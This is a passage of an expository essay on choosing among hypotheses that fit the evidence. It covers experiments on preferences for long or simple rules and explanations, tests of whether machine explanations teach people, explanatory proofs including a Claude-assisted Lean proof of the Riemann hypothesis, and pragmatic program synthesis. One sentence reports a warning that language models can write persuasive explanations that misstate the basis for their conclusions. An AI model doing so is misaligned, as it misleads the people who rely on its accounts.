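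In the first experiment, participants saw pairs of rules that covered about the same number of cases but usually differed in length. In one pair, about recognising edible mushrooms, the short rule had a single condition about smell, and the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores. Participants chose the rule they found more plausible and rated their preference as strong or weak. They were told that they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct.

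The table gives the correlation between difference in length and preference. The correlation can range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to favour longer rules.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
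| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

Participants didn't prefer short rules in any of the four subjects, and they preferred longer ones in two. But the clearest result comes from only ten pairs of rules, so it may partly reflect what those rules happened to mention. The analysis also treated every judgment as a separate data point, although the 250 judgments about mushrooms came from 84 people. The p-values therefore probably overstate how certain the results are.

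Some participants may have misunderstood the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually means both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. A person who reads a rule this way will think each added condition makes it cover more cases. In a second experiment, the researchers admitted only people who passed extra questions about the logical meaning of "and". The correlation for quality of life fell from 0.20 to −0.03, while the one for mushrooms fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. However, the extra questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entrance quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of life, and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms.

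Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for long rules to a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But adding a condition to a *rule* can make it more likely to hold, as it did for the law about hexed salt, so preferring the longer rule isn't always a fallacy. This defence applies only when the longer rule adds conditions to the shorter one, which isn't true of the two rules about edible mushrooms.

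A third experiment shows more clearly that people can accept a rule for the wrong reason. Participants judged rules about films and saw how often each rule had been right. In one pair, the rule that English-language films are bad was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. The rule that English-language films *from 2010* are bad was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. Across all the pairs, people tended to favour the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films each rule covered had no detectable effect. When extra conditions leave only a few cases, the percentage can easily rise by chance.

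The main objection to using these results as evidence about understanding is that nobody had to apply a rule to a new case. The study was designed to measure acceptance, and people can accept a rule that they would apply badly. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, found that people were more likely to agree with a computer's prediction when its explanation matched their intuitions. That is reasonable if their intuitions are good, but it can also lead them to accept a wrong prediction.

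Chen and colleagues also distinguish predicting a model's answers from judging whether those answers are right. They prove that explanations can help people predict the answers without any assumptions about people's intuitions, but cannot help them judge correctness without such assumptions. For example, a guard could learn to apply V∧D∧¬U without a single mistake and still turn away people with valid cards because they had umbrellas. The guard would need to know something about card locks to suspect that the umbrella condition was wrong.

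### What makes an explanation satisfying

Psychologists have studied such preferences for explanations of single events as well as general rules. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured how much probability people will give up for a simpler explanation. Participants read about an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When participants were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

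Choosing the single disease may be sensible, because having one disease is usually more likely than having two. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, using eight sets of numbers. In the most extreme set, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had one of the other diseases, and 620 had the other. If the diseases are independent, an alien's chance of having the single disease is 50/750, or about 7%, and its chance of having the other two together is (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67%. More than a third of the students who saw these numbers still chose the single disease.

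Across all eight sets, 71% chose the simpler explanation. The students responded to the numbers, but as if they had started out believing that the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the other (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Most could do the necessary arithmetic, since 69% solved a similar problem when asked directly.

The preference for simple explanations can also distort people's memory. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens that showed how common each disease was, and later estimated those frequencies from memory. Those who chose the simple explanation when it was unlikely tended to overestimate how common its disease was.

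Later work supports this finding but limits it. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo's 2016 review, describes a study in which children aged four to six weighed simplicity against probability much as the students had. Adults given the children's task, which made the numbers easier to see, showed no preference for simplicity. In the fourth of Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, people also gave up the simpler explanation when the probabilities clearly favoured the other. People seem to use simplicity mainly as a substitute for probabilities they don't know or can't easily work out.

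In these studies, an explanation counts as simpler if it leaves fewer causes unexplained, even if it is longer. Suppose a patient has lost weight and feels tired. A doctor could blame poor appetite and insomnia, or could add that depression caused both. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but leaves only one unexplained. In experiments with this structure, participants favoured the explanation with fewer *unexplained* causes, and Lombrozo reports no evidence that they favoured the one with fewer causes overall.

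Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* discusses research on everyday explanations by Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, who found that people preferred explanations with several causes. They suggested that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. The commentary suggests another reason, that people have learned that such events usually have several causes. Plants, for example, need good soil, sun and water. People had no such experience with the alien diseases, which may be why the two lines of research had different results.

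These preferences can lead people to favor explanations with irrelevant structure. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports that length was only part of the reason for such effects. Its 322 participants were more satisfied with longer explanations and, independently of length, with those that included irrelevant neuroscience.

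This finding has held up. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2023) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications and found a mild effect that varied considerably between studies. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing an explanation was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. So irrelevant neuroscience seems to affect people's feeling of understanding more than it affects their decisions.

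A related claim about pictures has held up less well. An experiment published in 2008 suggested that a brain image makes the text beside it more credible. After failing to build on this result, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually influential.

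The psychologist Christian Jarrett objected to work that extended this research to articles about education, because the neuroscience added to the articles came from real studies and arguably supported their claims. Readers who find such articles more convincing may be responding to evidence.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

An explanation that people like may still teach them nothing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can write persuasive explanations that misstate the basis for the models' conclusions, and recommends a test from the computer scientist Donald Michie. In 1988 Michie distinguished three standards for machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions, a strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an "ultra-strong" one also teaches people well enough that they perform better.

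Ai and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in 2020. One group of people studies some examples, while a comparable group studies the same examples and an explanation of a rule that a machine has learned from them. Both groups then answer new questions without looking back at what they studied. The *explanatory effect* is the average accuracy of the group with the explanation minus that of the group without it, so it is negative when the explanation did harm. If the group with the explanation scores 70% and the other group scores 60%, the effect is 10 percentage points.

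The experiment testing this used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise kept people from relying on what they already knew about noughts and crosses.

A program learned correct rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a *pair*, which is two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free:

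- **One move:** complete a winning set.
- **Two moves:** make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, because your opponent can block only one.
- **Three moves:** make a single pair, so that your opponent has to block it, then use the rule for two moves.

Participants answered 15 test questions, worked through nine training positions and then answered 15 more questions. In training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct, and one group also saw text and pictures explaining why. The main analysis covered 58 people with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

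The group with explanations did better on positions that a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028). Explanations made no difference for wins in one move. They lowered performance for wins in three moves (p = 0.005), even though the rule was correct.

Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a *cognitive window*. An explanation does harm if the rule is too complex to learn, and it doesn't help unless applying the rule takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. The rule for one move saves no work, because the player has to look for a winning move anyway. The full rule for three moves has seven parts, and people seem to have learned only some of them. When asked to describe their strategies, no participant gave a good description for these positions. Someone who remembers only "make a pair", for example, might choose a pair that doesn't lead to a win.

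The explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't test it independently, because the researchers used the same participants' answers to estimate how many parts people could learn. The evidence for a benefit is also weak. If we correct for testing three kinds of position by multiplying the p-values by three, the harm is still significant (0.015) but the benefit isn't (0.084). Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many people already played well. A student trial of the Island Game was too small to be conclusive, with two people in one group and seven in the other.

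Later studies by members of the same team extended the work to new tasks rather than replicating it exactly. In 2022 Ai and colleagues taught sorting to people with no background in programming, who had to arrange fruit by weight using a balance. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first. Within each order, some also received explanations of merging. People sorted better when they learned merging first, and those who also had explanations adapted their strategies in ways that improved their performance. Teaching order therefore affected how well people could use what they had learned, although it isn't part of a rule's length.

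The most recent trial found no overall benefit. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults most evenly, just as the best query about the door splits the remaining hypotheses. Participants then tried the same strategy on blocked water pipes and on searching an ordered list. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 received no explanations, 62 received explanations that language models wrote from a learned program, and 42 received short explanations by experts.

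The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). A trial with groups of this size could easily miss a small effect, so the results don't show that explanations are useless, but they don't support the earlier finding of a benefit or the finding of harm either.

A further analysis included only the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In the circuit task, those given the experts' explanations did better than those given none (p = 0.046) and better than those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision, while the language models' were better organised but wordy. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it selects people by a single answer, so it is more a reason to run another trial than a result to rely on.

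Before the trial, the researchers also had language models grade explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The models rated explanations written by language models higher than the plain templates from the Island Game and sorting experiments. Those templates had helped at least some people perform better, but the higher-rated explanations in the new trial did not.

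## Proofs that are correct but hard to learn from

In mathematics, a computer can determine whether a proof is correct. A valid proof covers every case, so no further example can disprove it, whereas one more visitor might disprove a rule for the door. If readers learn little from a proof that passes the checker, the fault must be in its explanation.

### Two proofs about odd numbers

The first n odd numbers always add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². One proof uses *induction*, which establishes a claim for the first number and then shows that it passes from each number to the next:

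1. The claim holds for n = 1, because 1 = 1².
2. Suppose the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)², so the claim also holds for k + 1.

The other proof builds a square from smaller squares. Each digit in this grid stands for a dot, and gives the step at which we add it:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The four steps add 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots. To enlarge any k-by-k square, we add k dots on the right, k underneath and one in the corner. That makes 2k + 1, the next odd number, and the result is always another square.

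Both proofs rely on the equation k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². But to use the induction, someone must already have guessed that the answer is n², whereas a reader can find it from the grid. The grid also suggests trying the same approach with cubes. Enlarging a cube of k³ dots to the next size takes 3k² + 3k + 1 more dots, so sums like 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64 always give cubes.

A reader who is comfortable with algebra may get the same idea without the grid, by noticing that (k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1. The odd numbers are therefore the gaps between consecutive squares, so adding up the gaps must give a square.

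### What makes a proof explanatory

The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that a proof explains a theorem if it depends on a *characterising property* of something the theorem mentions. If we replace that thing with a related one, the same line of proof should give a related theorem. The grid proof fits this standard well. Squares grow by L-shaped strips, and if we replace them with cubes, which grow by layers, we get the result about 1 + 7 + 19 + 37.

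But the induction meets Steiner's conditions just as well. With (k + 1)³ = k³ + 3k² + 3k + 1 in the second step, it proves the corresponding result about cubes. It also uses a characterising property, which Steiner thought inductions don't do. It relies on the facts that 1² = 1 and that consecutive squares differ by 2k + 1, and the squares are the only sequence for which both are true. Steiner's account may also exclude too much. In 2005 Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu discussed a proof by Alfred Pringsheim about when infinite sums converge. Pringsheim considered it explanatory, but it doesn't fit Steiner's conditions.

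Marc Lange's account (2014) starts from what strikes us about a theorem. A proof explains the theorem if it derives the striking feature from a similar feature of the set-up. For example, type the three digits in any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad, then type them again in reverse, as in 123321 or 951159. All 16 numbers that we can make this way are multiples of 37. Sixteen divisions prove it, but they leave it looking like a coincidence. Lange prefers a proof that treats the numbers alike. The digits on any line are evenly spaced, so we can call them a, a + d and a + 2d, and the whole number is then

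111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d),

where 1,221 = 33 × 37. Similarly, the striking thing about the sum of odd numbers is that it is a perfect square, and the grid explains this by working with squares throughout.

Lange accepts that what stands out about a result depends on the context, and that if nothing stands out, there is nothing for a proof to explain. An expert and a beginner notice different things, so the same proof might explain a result to one and not to the other. A good proof can also make people notice that a result was remarkable.

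Lange has a separate argument that proofs by induction generally don't explain what they prove. We could prove the claim about odd numbers for n = 5, then work upward from 5 and downward to 1, one number at a time. If the usual induction explains the claim, the case n = 1 helps to explain the case n = 5. If the second proof also explains it, the case n = 5 helps to explain the case n = 1. Together, these explanations would be circular, and Lange sees no reason to favour either proof. A critic could favour the usual induction because the second proof needs an extra step to get from each number down to the one before.

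Michael Resnik and David Kushner (1987) doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself. They thought a proof explains only as an answer to someone's why-question, much as van Fraassen thought about explanation in science. This view fits the disagreement over the grid. But when Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians in 2021 to compare several proofs of the same statement by how well they explained it, they found very high agreement. This doesn't refute the sceptics, since mathematicians have similar training, but it does suggest that "explanatory for mathematicians" is a fairly stable property, even if a proof has it only in relation to its readers.

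### Four colours

The best-known complaint about a correct but unhelpful proof concerns the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They used a computer to check that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists. Like the calculator theorem, this four-colour theorem was proved by checking cases, and no known formula replaces them.

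In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that this proof was controversial mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted that the proof was correct. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the theorem now has a fully formal proof. That removes any remaining doubt about correctness, but it doesn't address the complaint Thurston described.

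### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis (1859) is about the zeta function. For s > 1 this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every s at which the function is zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. It is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a standard estimate.

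On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that there was no paper in English. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

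The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the code proves the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and neither Lean's own checker nor an independently written one found any errors. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says people use several checkers because a bug in one will hopefully not be in the others, and because in 2026 AI models had become very good at finding such bugs.

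Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that these checks don't cover the written explanation. The explanation might be wrong even when the proof passes the check. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. They showed that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't correspond to the written proof that came with it, so the check didn't show that the written proof was valid.

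Mathematicians did learn something from the long version. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, summarises the argument in three stages:

1. **Arithmetic.** A certain weighted sum over primes, minus its expected value, stays below about √x throughout arbitrarily late ranges of x.
2. **Analysis.** A zero with real part above 1/2 would conflict with that bound, so there are none.
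3. **Reflection.** A known symmetry pairs each zero on one side of the line with a zero on the other, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third stages use familiar methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI, that deduces the hypothesis from a bound of this kind. The guide reduces the bound to 13 further hypotheses in classical terms and doesn't prove any of them outright.

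So mathematicians soon had an outline, but not the reason the theorem is true. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

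### The same theorem in 76,000 lines

Much of the length came from how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's guess: "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". But Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that volunteers tried to remove all the code that the final theorems never used. This would have shortened the proof by about 8% at most, and the trimmed version never compiled.

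On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions.

| Version | Lines of code | Written for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | about 17 million | the checker |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | people, with documentation and guides |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | the shortest possible code |

Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original with less than half a percent of the lines. The deletion test had found only that nearly all the original code was necessary given the rest of that code, and a different arrangement needed far less.

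According to Jay, the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest built the tools for that argument, including established theories that Lean's library lacked, so not all of the proof's length was irrelevant structure. A number theorist writing for colleagues would cite those theories. The length of a formal proof therefore depends on what the library already contains, just as description length depends on the language.

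The two editions also show that a shorter proof is not always clearer. The people who rewrote the proof evidently thought readers needed comments and about four times as much code as the checker required.

So far, shortening the proof has made it easier to check more than it has made it easier to understand. Jay reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, draws on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide to give a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average over certain primes. This makes the analysis easier to follow, but Holtz notes that the paper doesn't derive the key arithmetic bound, so readers still have to take the difficult step from the code. Holtz's paper appeared only a week after the rewrite, so it is too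 early to conclude that the shorter proof won't help readers understand.

### Solved problems and understanding

Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Over 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

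The medallists explain that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for new ideas, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now produce the solution without that process. Companies often rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. They fear that an ever faster supply of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground".

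In most of the famous cases, problems that were solved were also understood, just as valid cards and missing umbrellas occurred together in the door's daytime records. The four-colour theorem was an early exception, and AI has produced many more.

The best reply is, first, that it is valuable to know that something is true. Hales says the most important thing about mathematics is its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Many theorems have the form "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. That condition is now met, so the test is certain to be right whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis holds. Mathematicians have also built on other AI results within weeks. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón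 Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several cases that followed a release by OpenAI in October. In one, Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam extended a bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices from complex numbers to all fields, which are number systems that allow division.

The second part of the reply is that people can work out an explanation afterwards. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that understanding is the goal but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

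The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof without fully understanding it. Another number theorist, Persiflage (2026), disagrees in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away instead. Finding a proof and understanding it used to happen together, but now they can happen at different times. Persiflage ends the post with "Now the work on RH can begin", and also tells students that understanding is the goal.

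In August 2026 Alpöge and Furman used Claude to prove that more than 2/3 of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) is one good example of such work so far. Ye later found a new proof based on older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu, and asks whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since superseded the 2/3 result, but Ye's question is about which ideas were needed, and checking a proof can't settle that.

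The medallists could accept all of this and still worry, because they say that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them. The Riemann hypothesis has plenty of them. Hundreds of mathematicians came to Jack Thorne's lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, as Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and most are unlikely to attract as much attention.

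The incentives make this problem worse. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean as a time stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that explains it. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao proposed giving less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Under that system, a paper like Ye's would earn more credit than it does now.

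## Other ways to choose among hypotheses that fit

The rules V∧D and D∧¬U both fit all six records, and each has two literals, so counting literals can't decide between them. Breaking the tie requires other information, such as knowledge about doors or another visit.

### Background knowledge

Most people choose V∧D because they know that card readers are there to keep out people without cards. Suppose that, before seeing the log, someone who knows this gives V∧D a 90% chance of being the rule, V∧D∧¬U a 9% chance and D∧¬U a 1% chance. All three rules fit the log, so V∧D is still 90 times as probable as D∧¬U afterwards, and that difference comes entirely from what the person already knew.

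This differs from preferring short rules. Some museums make visitors leave their umbrellas in the cloakroom. Someone who knew that the door led to a gallery in such a museum could reasonably favour V∧D∧¬U given the same six records.

Background knowledge can even give us reason to expect that new cases will differ from old ones. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) points out that no rule of induction holds for every possible body of background knowledge. For example, in a raffle with one prize, once we see a ticket win, we can be certain that the next one will lose.

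It can be hard to state background knowledge that settles a question without assuming the answer. The economist Manski (2026) suggests, in a discussion of Goodman's riddle about green and grue in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, that someone who knows the physics of colour and assumes that objects' physical properties are stable could reasonably expect green things to stay green. But "all emeralds are grue" does not require any stone to change colour. To reject it, this person must also assume that unexamined emeralds are like the examined ones, which is the prediction in dispute.

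### Asking for another record

Someone who can try the door can choose between V∧D and D∧¬U without such assumptions. One daytime visit with a valid card and an umbrella (1110) will eliminate one of them.

When there are more than two candidates, some questions eliminate more of them than others. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, score a question by the share of candidates it is certain to eliminate, whatever the answer:

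score = 1 − (largest number of candidates left by any answer) / (number of candidates).

The table applies this to the three conjunctions that fit the log.

| Question | Rules left by each answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the door open at 1100? | open: all three | 0 |
| Does it open at 1110? | open: V∧D; shut: D∧¬U, V∧D∧¬U | 1/3 |
| Does it open at 0100? | open: D∧¬U; shut: V∧D, V∧D∧¬U | 1/3 |
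| At which of 1110 and 0100 does it open? | 1110 only: V∧D; 0100 only: D∧¬U; neither: V∧D∧¬U | 2/3 |

The score treats all candidates as equally likely. If they aren't, we can choose the question we expect to give the most information. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is the question whose answer we are least sure of. With the percentages above, the door has a 90% chance of opening at 1110 and a 1% chance at 0100. Asking about 1110 gives 0.47 bits of information on average, and asking about 0100 gives 0.08, so we should ask about the umbrella first. The paper also proves that finding the best questions is hard in general, so its method picks one good question at a time.

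The most informative example may be hard for a person to label. Barnaby and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who wants software to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo as an example, but she is the only person in it who is smiling and the only one with blonde hair. The programs "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde" therefore fit her example too. A photo of a large crowd might distinguish all these programs, but Alice would have to mark every face correctly.

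Their system, Socrates, instead describes an imaginary photo of Alice and two others, one smiling but not blonde and the other blonde but not smiling, and asks which faces should stay clear. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of complicated questions to keep the ones it asks readable. In tests on four kinds of task, Socrates always found the intended program, whereas earlier methods failed on up to 36% of the problems. Users also answered its questions 38% more accurately.

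The method assumes that the intended program is among the candidates. If the lock's rule isn't a conjunction, asking about 1110 and 0100 could still leave us with one conjunction and no sign that it is wrong.

No question about visitors can separate V∧D from the coat rule, (V∧D∧R)∨(V∧D∧¬R), so Socrates stops once all the remaining programs behave alike and returns any of them. To choose between wordings, we have to ask about the rule itself. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes asking users of FlashFill, a tool that writes spreadsheet formulas from examples, whether a particular input should appear in the program. If someone says that the coat shouldn't appear in the lock's rule, that rules out the coat rule.

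### Why someone chose these examples

When people explain a rule with examples, they usually choose examples that make the rule clear, and a listener can use this to choose among the rules that fit. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses this reasoning to write programs from a user's examples.

Simpler methods of choosing among programs that fit can fail. A user gives the example "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman". A program that always prints "Mr Feynman" fits, so some systems penalise programs that contain fixed text. One such system instead chose a program that copied the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard". That program relied on a coincidence, so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

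The door example illustrates their alternative. If we ignore the coat, 110 means a valid card in daytime with no umbrella. The three candidate rules, V∧D, D∧¬U and V∧D∧¬U, are equally probable. A teacher who knows the rule shows one case in which the door opens, and chooses 110.

1. A *literal listener* gives the same probability to every rule that fits. After 110, each of the three rules gets 1/3. After 111, only V∧D would fit, and after 010, only D∧¬U would.
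2. An *informative teacher* shows each case with a probability proportional to the literal listener's chance of then guessing the right rule. For V∧D, the chances are 1/3 after 110 and 1 after 111, so the teacher shows 110 with probability 1/4 and 111 with probability 3/4. For D∧¬U, the teacher likewise shows 110 with probability 1/4 and 010 with probability 3/4. For V∧D∧¬U, the door opens only at 110, so the teacher must show that.
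3. A *pragmatic listener* assumes that the teacher chose this way and applies Bayes' theorem. The three rules get weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1, which add up to 3/2. Dividing by this total gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

| Rule | Chance that the teacher shows 110 | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V∧D | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| D∧¬U | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| V∧D∧¬U | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

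The pragmatic listener therefore prefers the longest rule, contrary to Occam's razor. A teacher who meant V∧D would probably have shown someone getting in with an umbrella.

Some of this preference doesn't depend on the teacher being helpful. If the teacher picked at random from the cases in which the door opens, the chances of seeing 110 under the three hypotheses would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and V∧D∧¬U would already have a probability of 1/2.

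The result also depends heavily on which examples the teacher could show. If the teacher could also show refusals, the same calculation would give 6/19, 6/19 and 7/19, or about 32%, 32% and 37%. A teacher who meant V∧D∧¬U could then have shown the door staying shut at 111, so 110 would be an uninformative choice for all three rules.

Background knowledge can also outweigh the teacher's choice. If only openings are allowed and the listener initially assigns 90% probability to V∧D, 1% to D∧¬U and 9% to V∧D∧¬U, seeing 110 from the same teacher lowers the probability of V∧D only to about 71%.

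### Tests with people

Pu and colleagues tested a literal and a pragmatic system with 48 people. Each person placed a few symbols on a 7-by-7 grid to get an on-screen robot to reproduce each of ten patterns. After every symbol, the robot showed its best guess from 17,976 possible patterns. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 3.2), and 77% found it easier to work with. With the pragmatic robot, people could mark the corners of a pattern and let it infer the size, whereas they often had to show the literal robot the empty squares outside the pattern.

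The researchers also compared pragmatic inference with a hand-written preference for patterns with fewer symbols and fewer kinds of symbol. With a simulated teacher, the pragmatic system needed 3.3 examples on average and the system with the simplicity preference needed 3.8. The difference is small, and the simulated teacher chose examples in exactly the way the pragmatic system expected.

Exact pragmatic inference is slow because the listener has to consider every example the teacher could have shown for every program. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024), Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues do most of this work in advance. They simulate many conversations and combine the results into one ranking of all programs. The system then returns the highest-ranked program that fits the user's examples. In a study with eight people, it found the intended text pattern 94% of the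 time, compared with 66% for a literal system.

They also prove that a fixed ranking of rules works as well as pragmatic inference when the teacher gives only one example. In the door calculation, V∧D∧¬U gets four times the weight of either shorter rule whenever both fit the example. So with one example, pragmatic inference is a fixed preference among rules, like Occam's razor, but the preference comes from which examples were available, not from the rules' length. With several examples, rule A can rank above rule B after one set of examples and below it after another, so no single ranking is always right.

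Pragmatic listeners can favour a general rule over a specific one. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, trained a neural network on examples that a simulated teacher had chosen to be informative. In a test with 11 people, this pragmatic network found the intended pattern within ten examples 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a literal network trained on random examples. One user wanted capital letters followed by two to four i's, and gave the examples Aiii, Bii, BBiiii and AAAAAAAAAAii. The pragmatic network found the general rule, while the literal network produced one that fits every example but is too specific, because it allows only A's or only B's before the i's.

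### When the assumption of a helpful teacher fails

The six records in the door's log describe whoever happened to arrive, and nobody chose them. If people with valid cards park in the garage and never carry umbrellas, the log will contain 1100 and 1101 but not 1110, even if the rule is V∧D. A pragmatic listener would treat the absence of 1110 as a hint and wrongly favour V∧D∧¬U.

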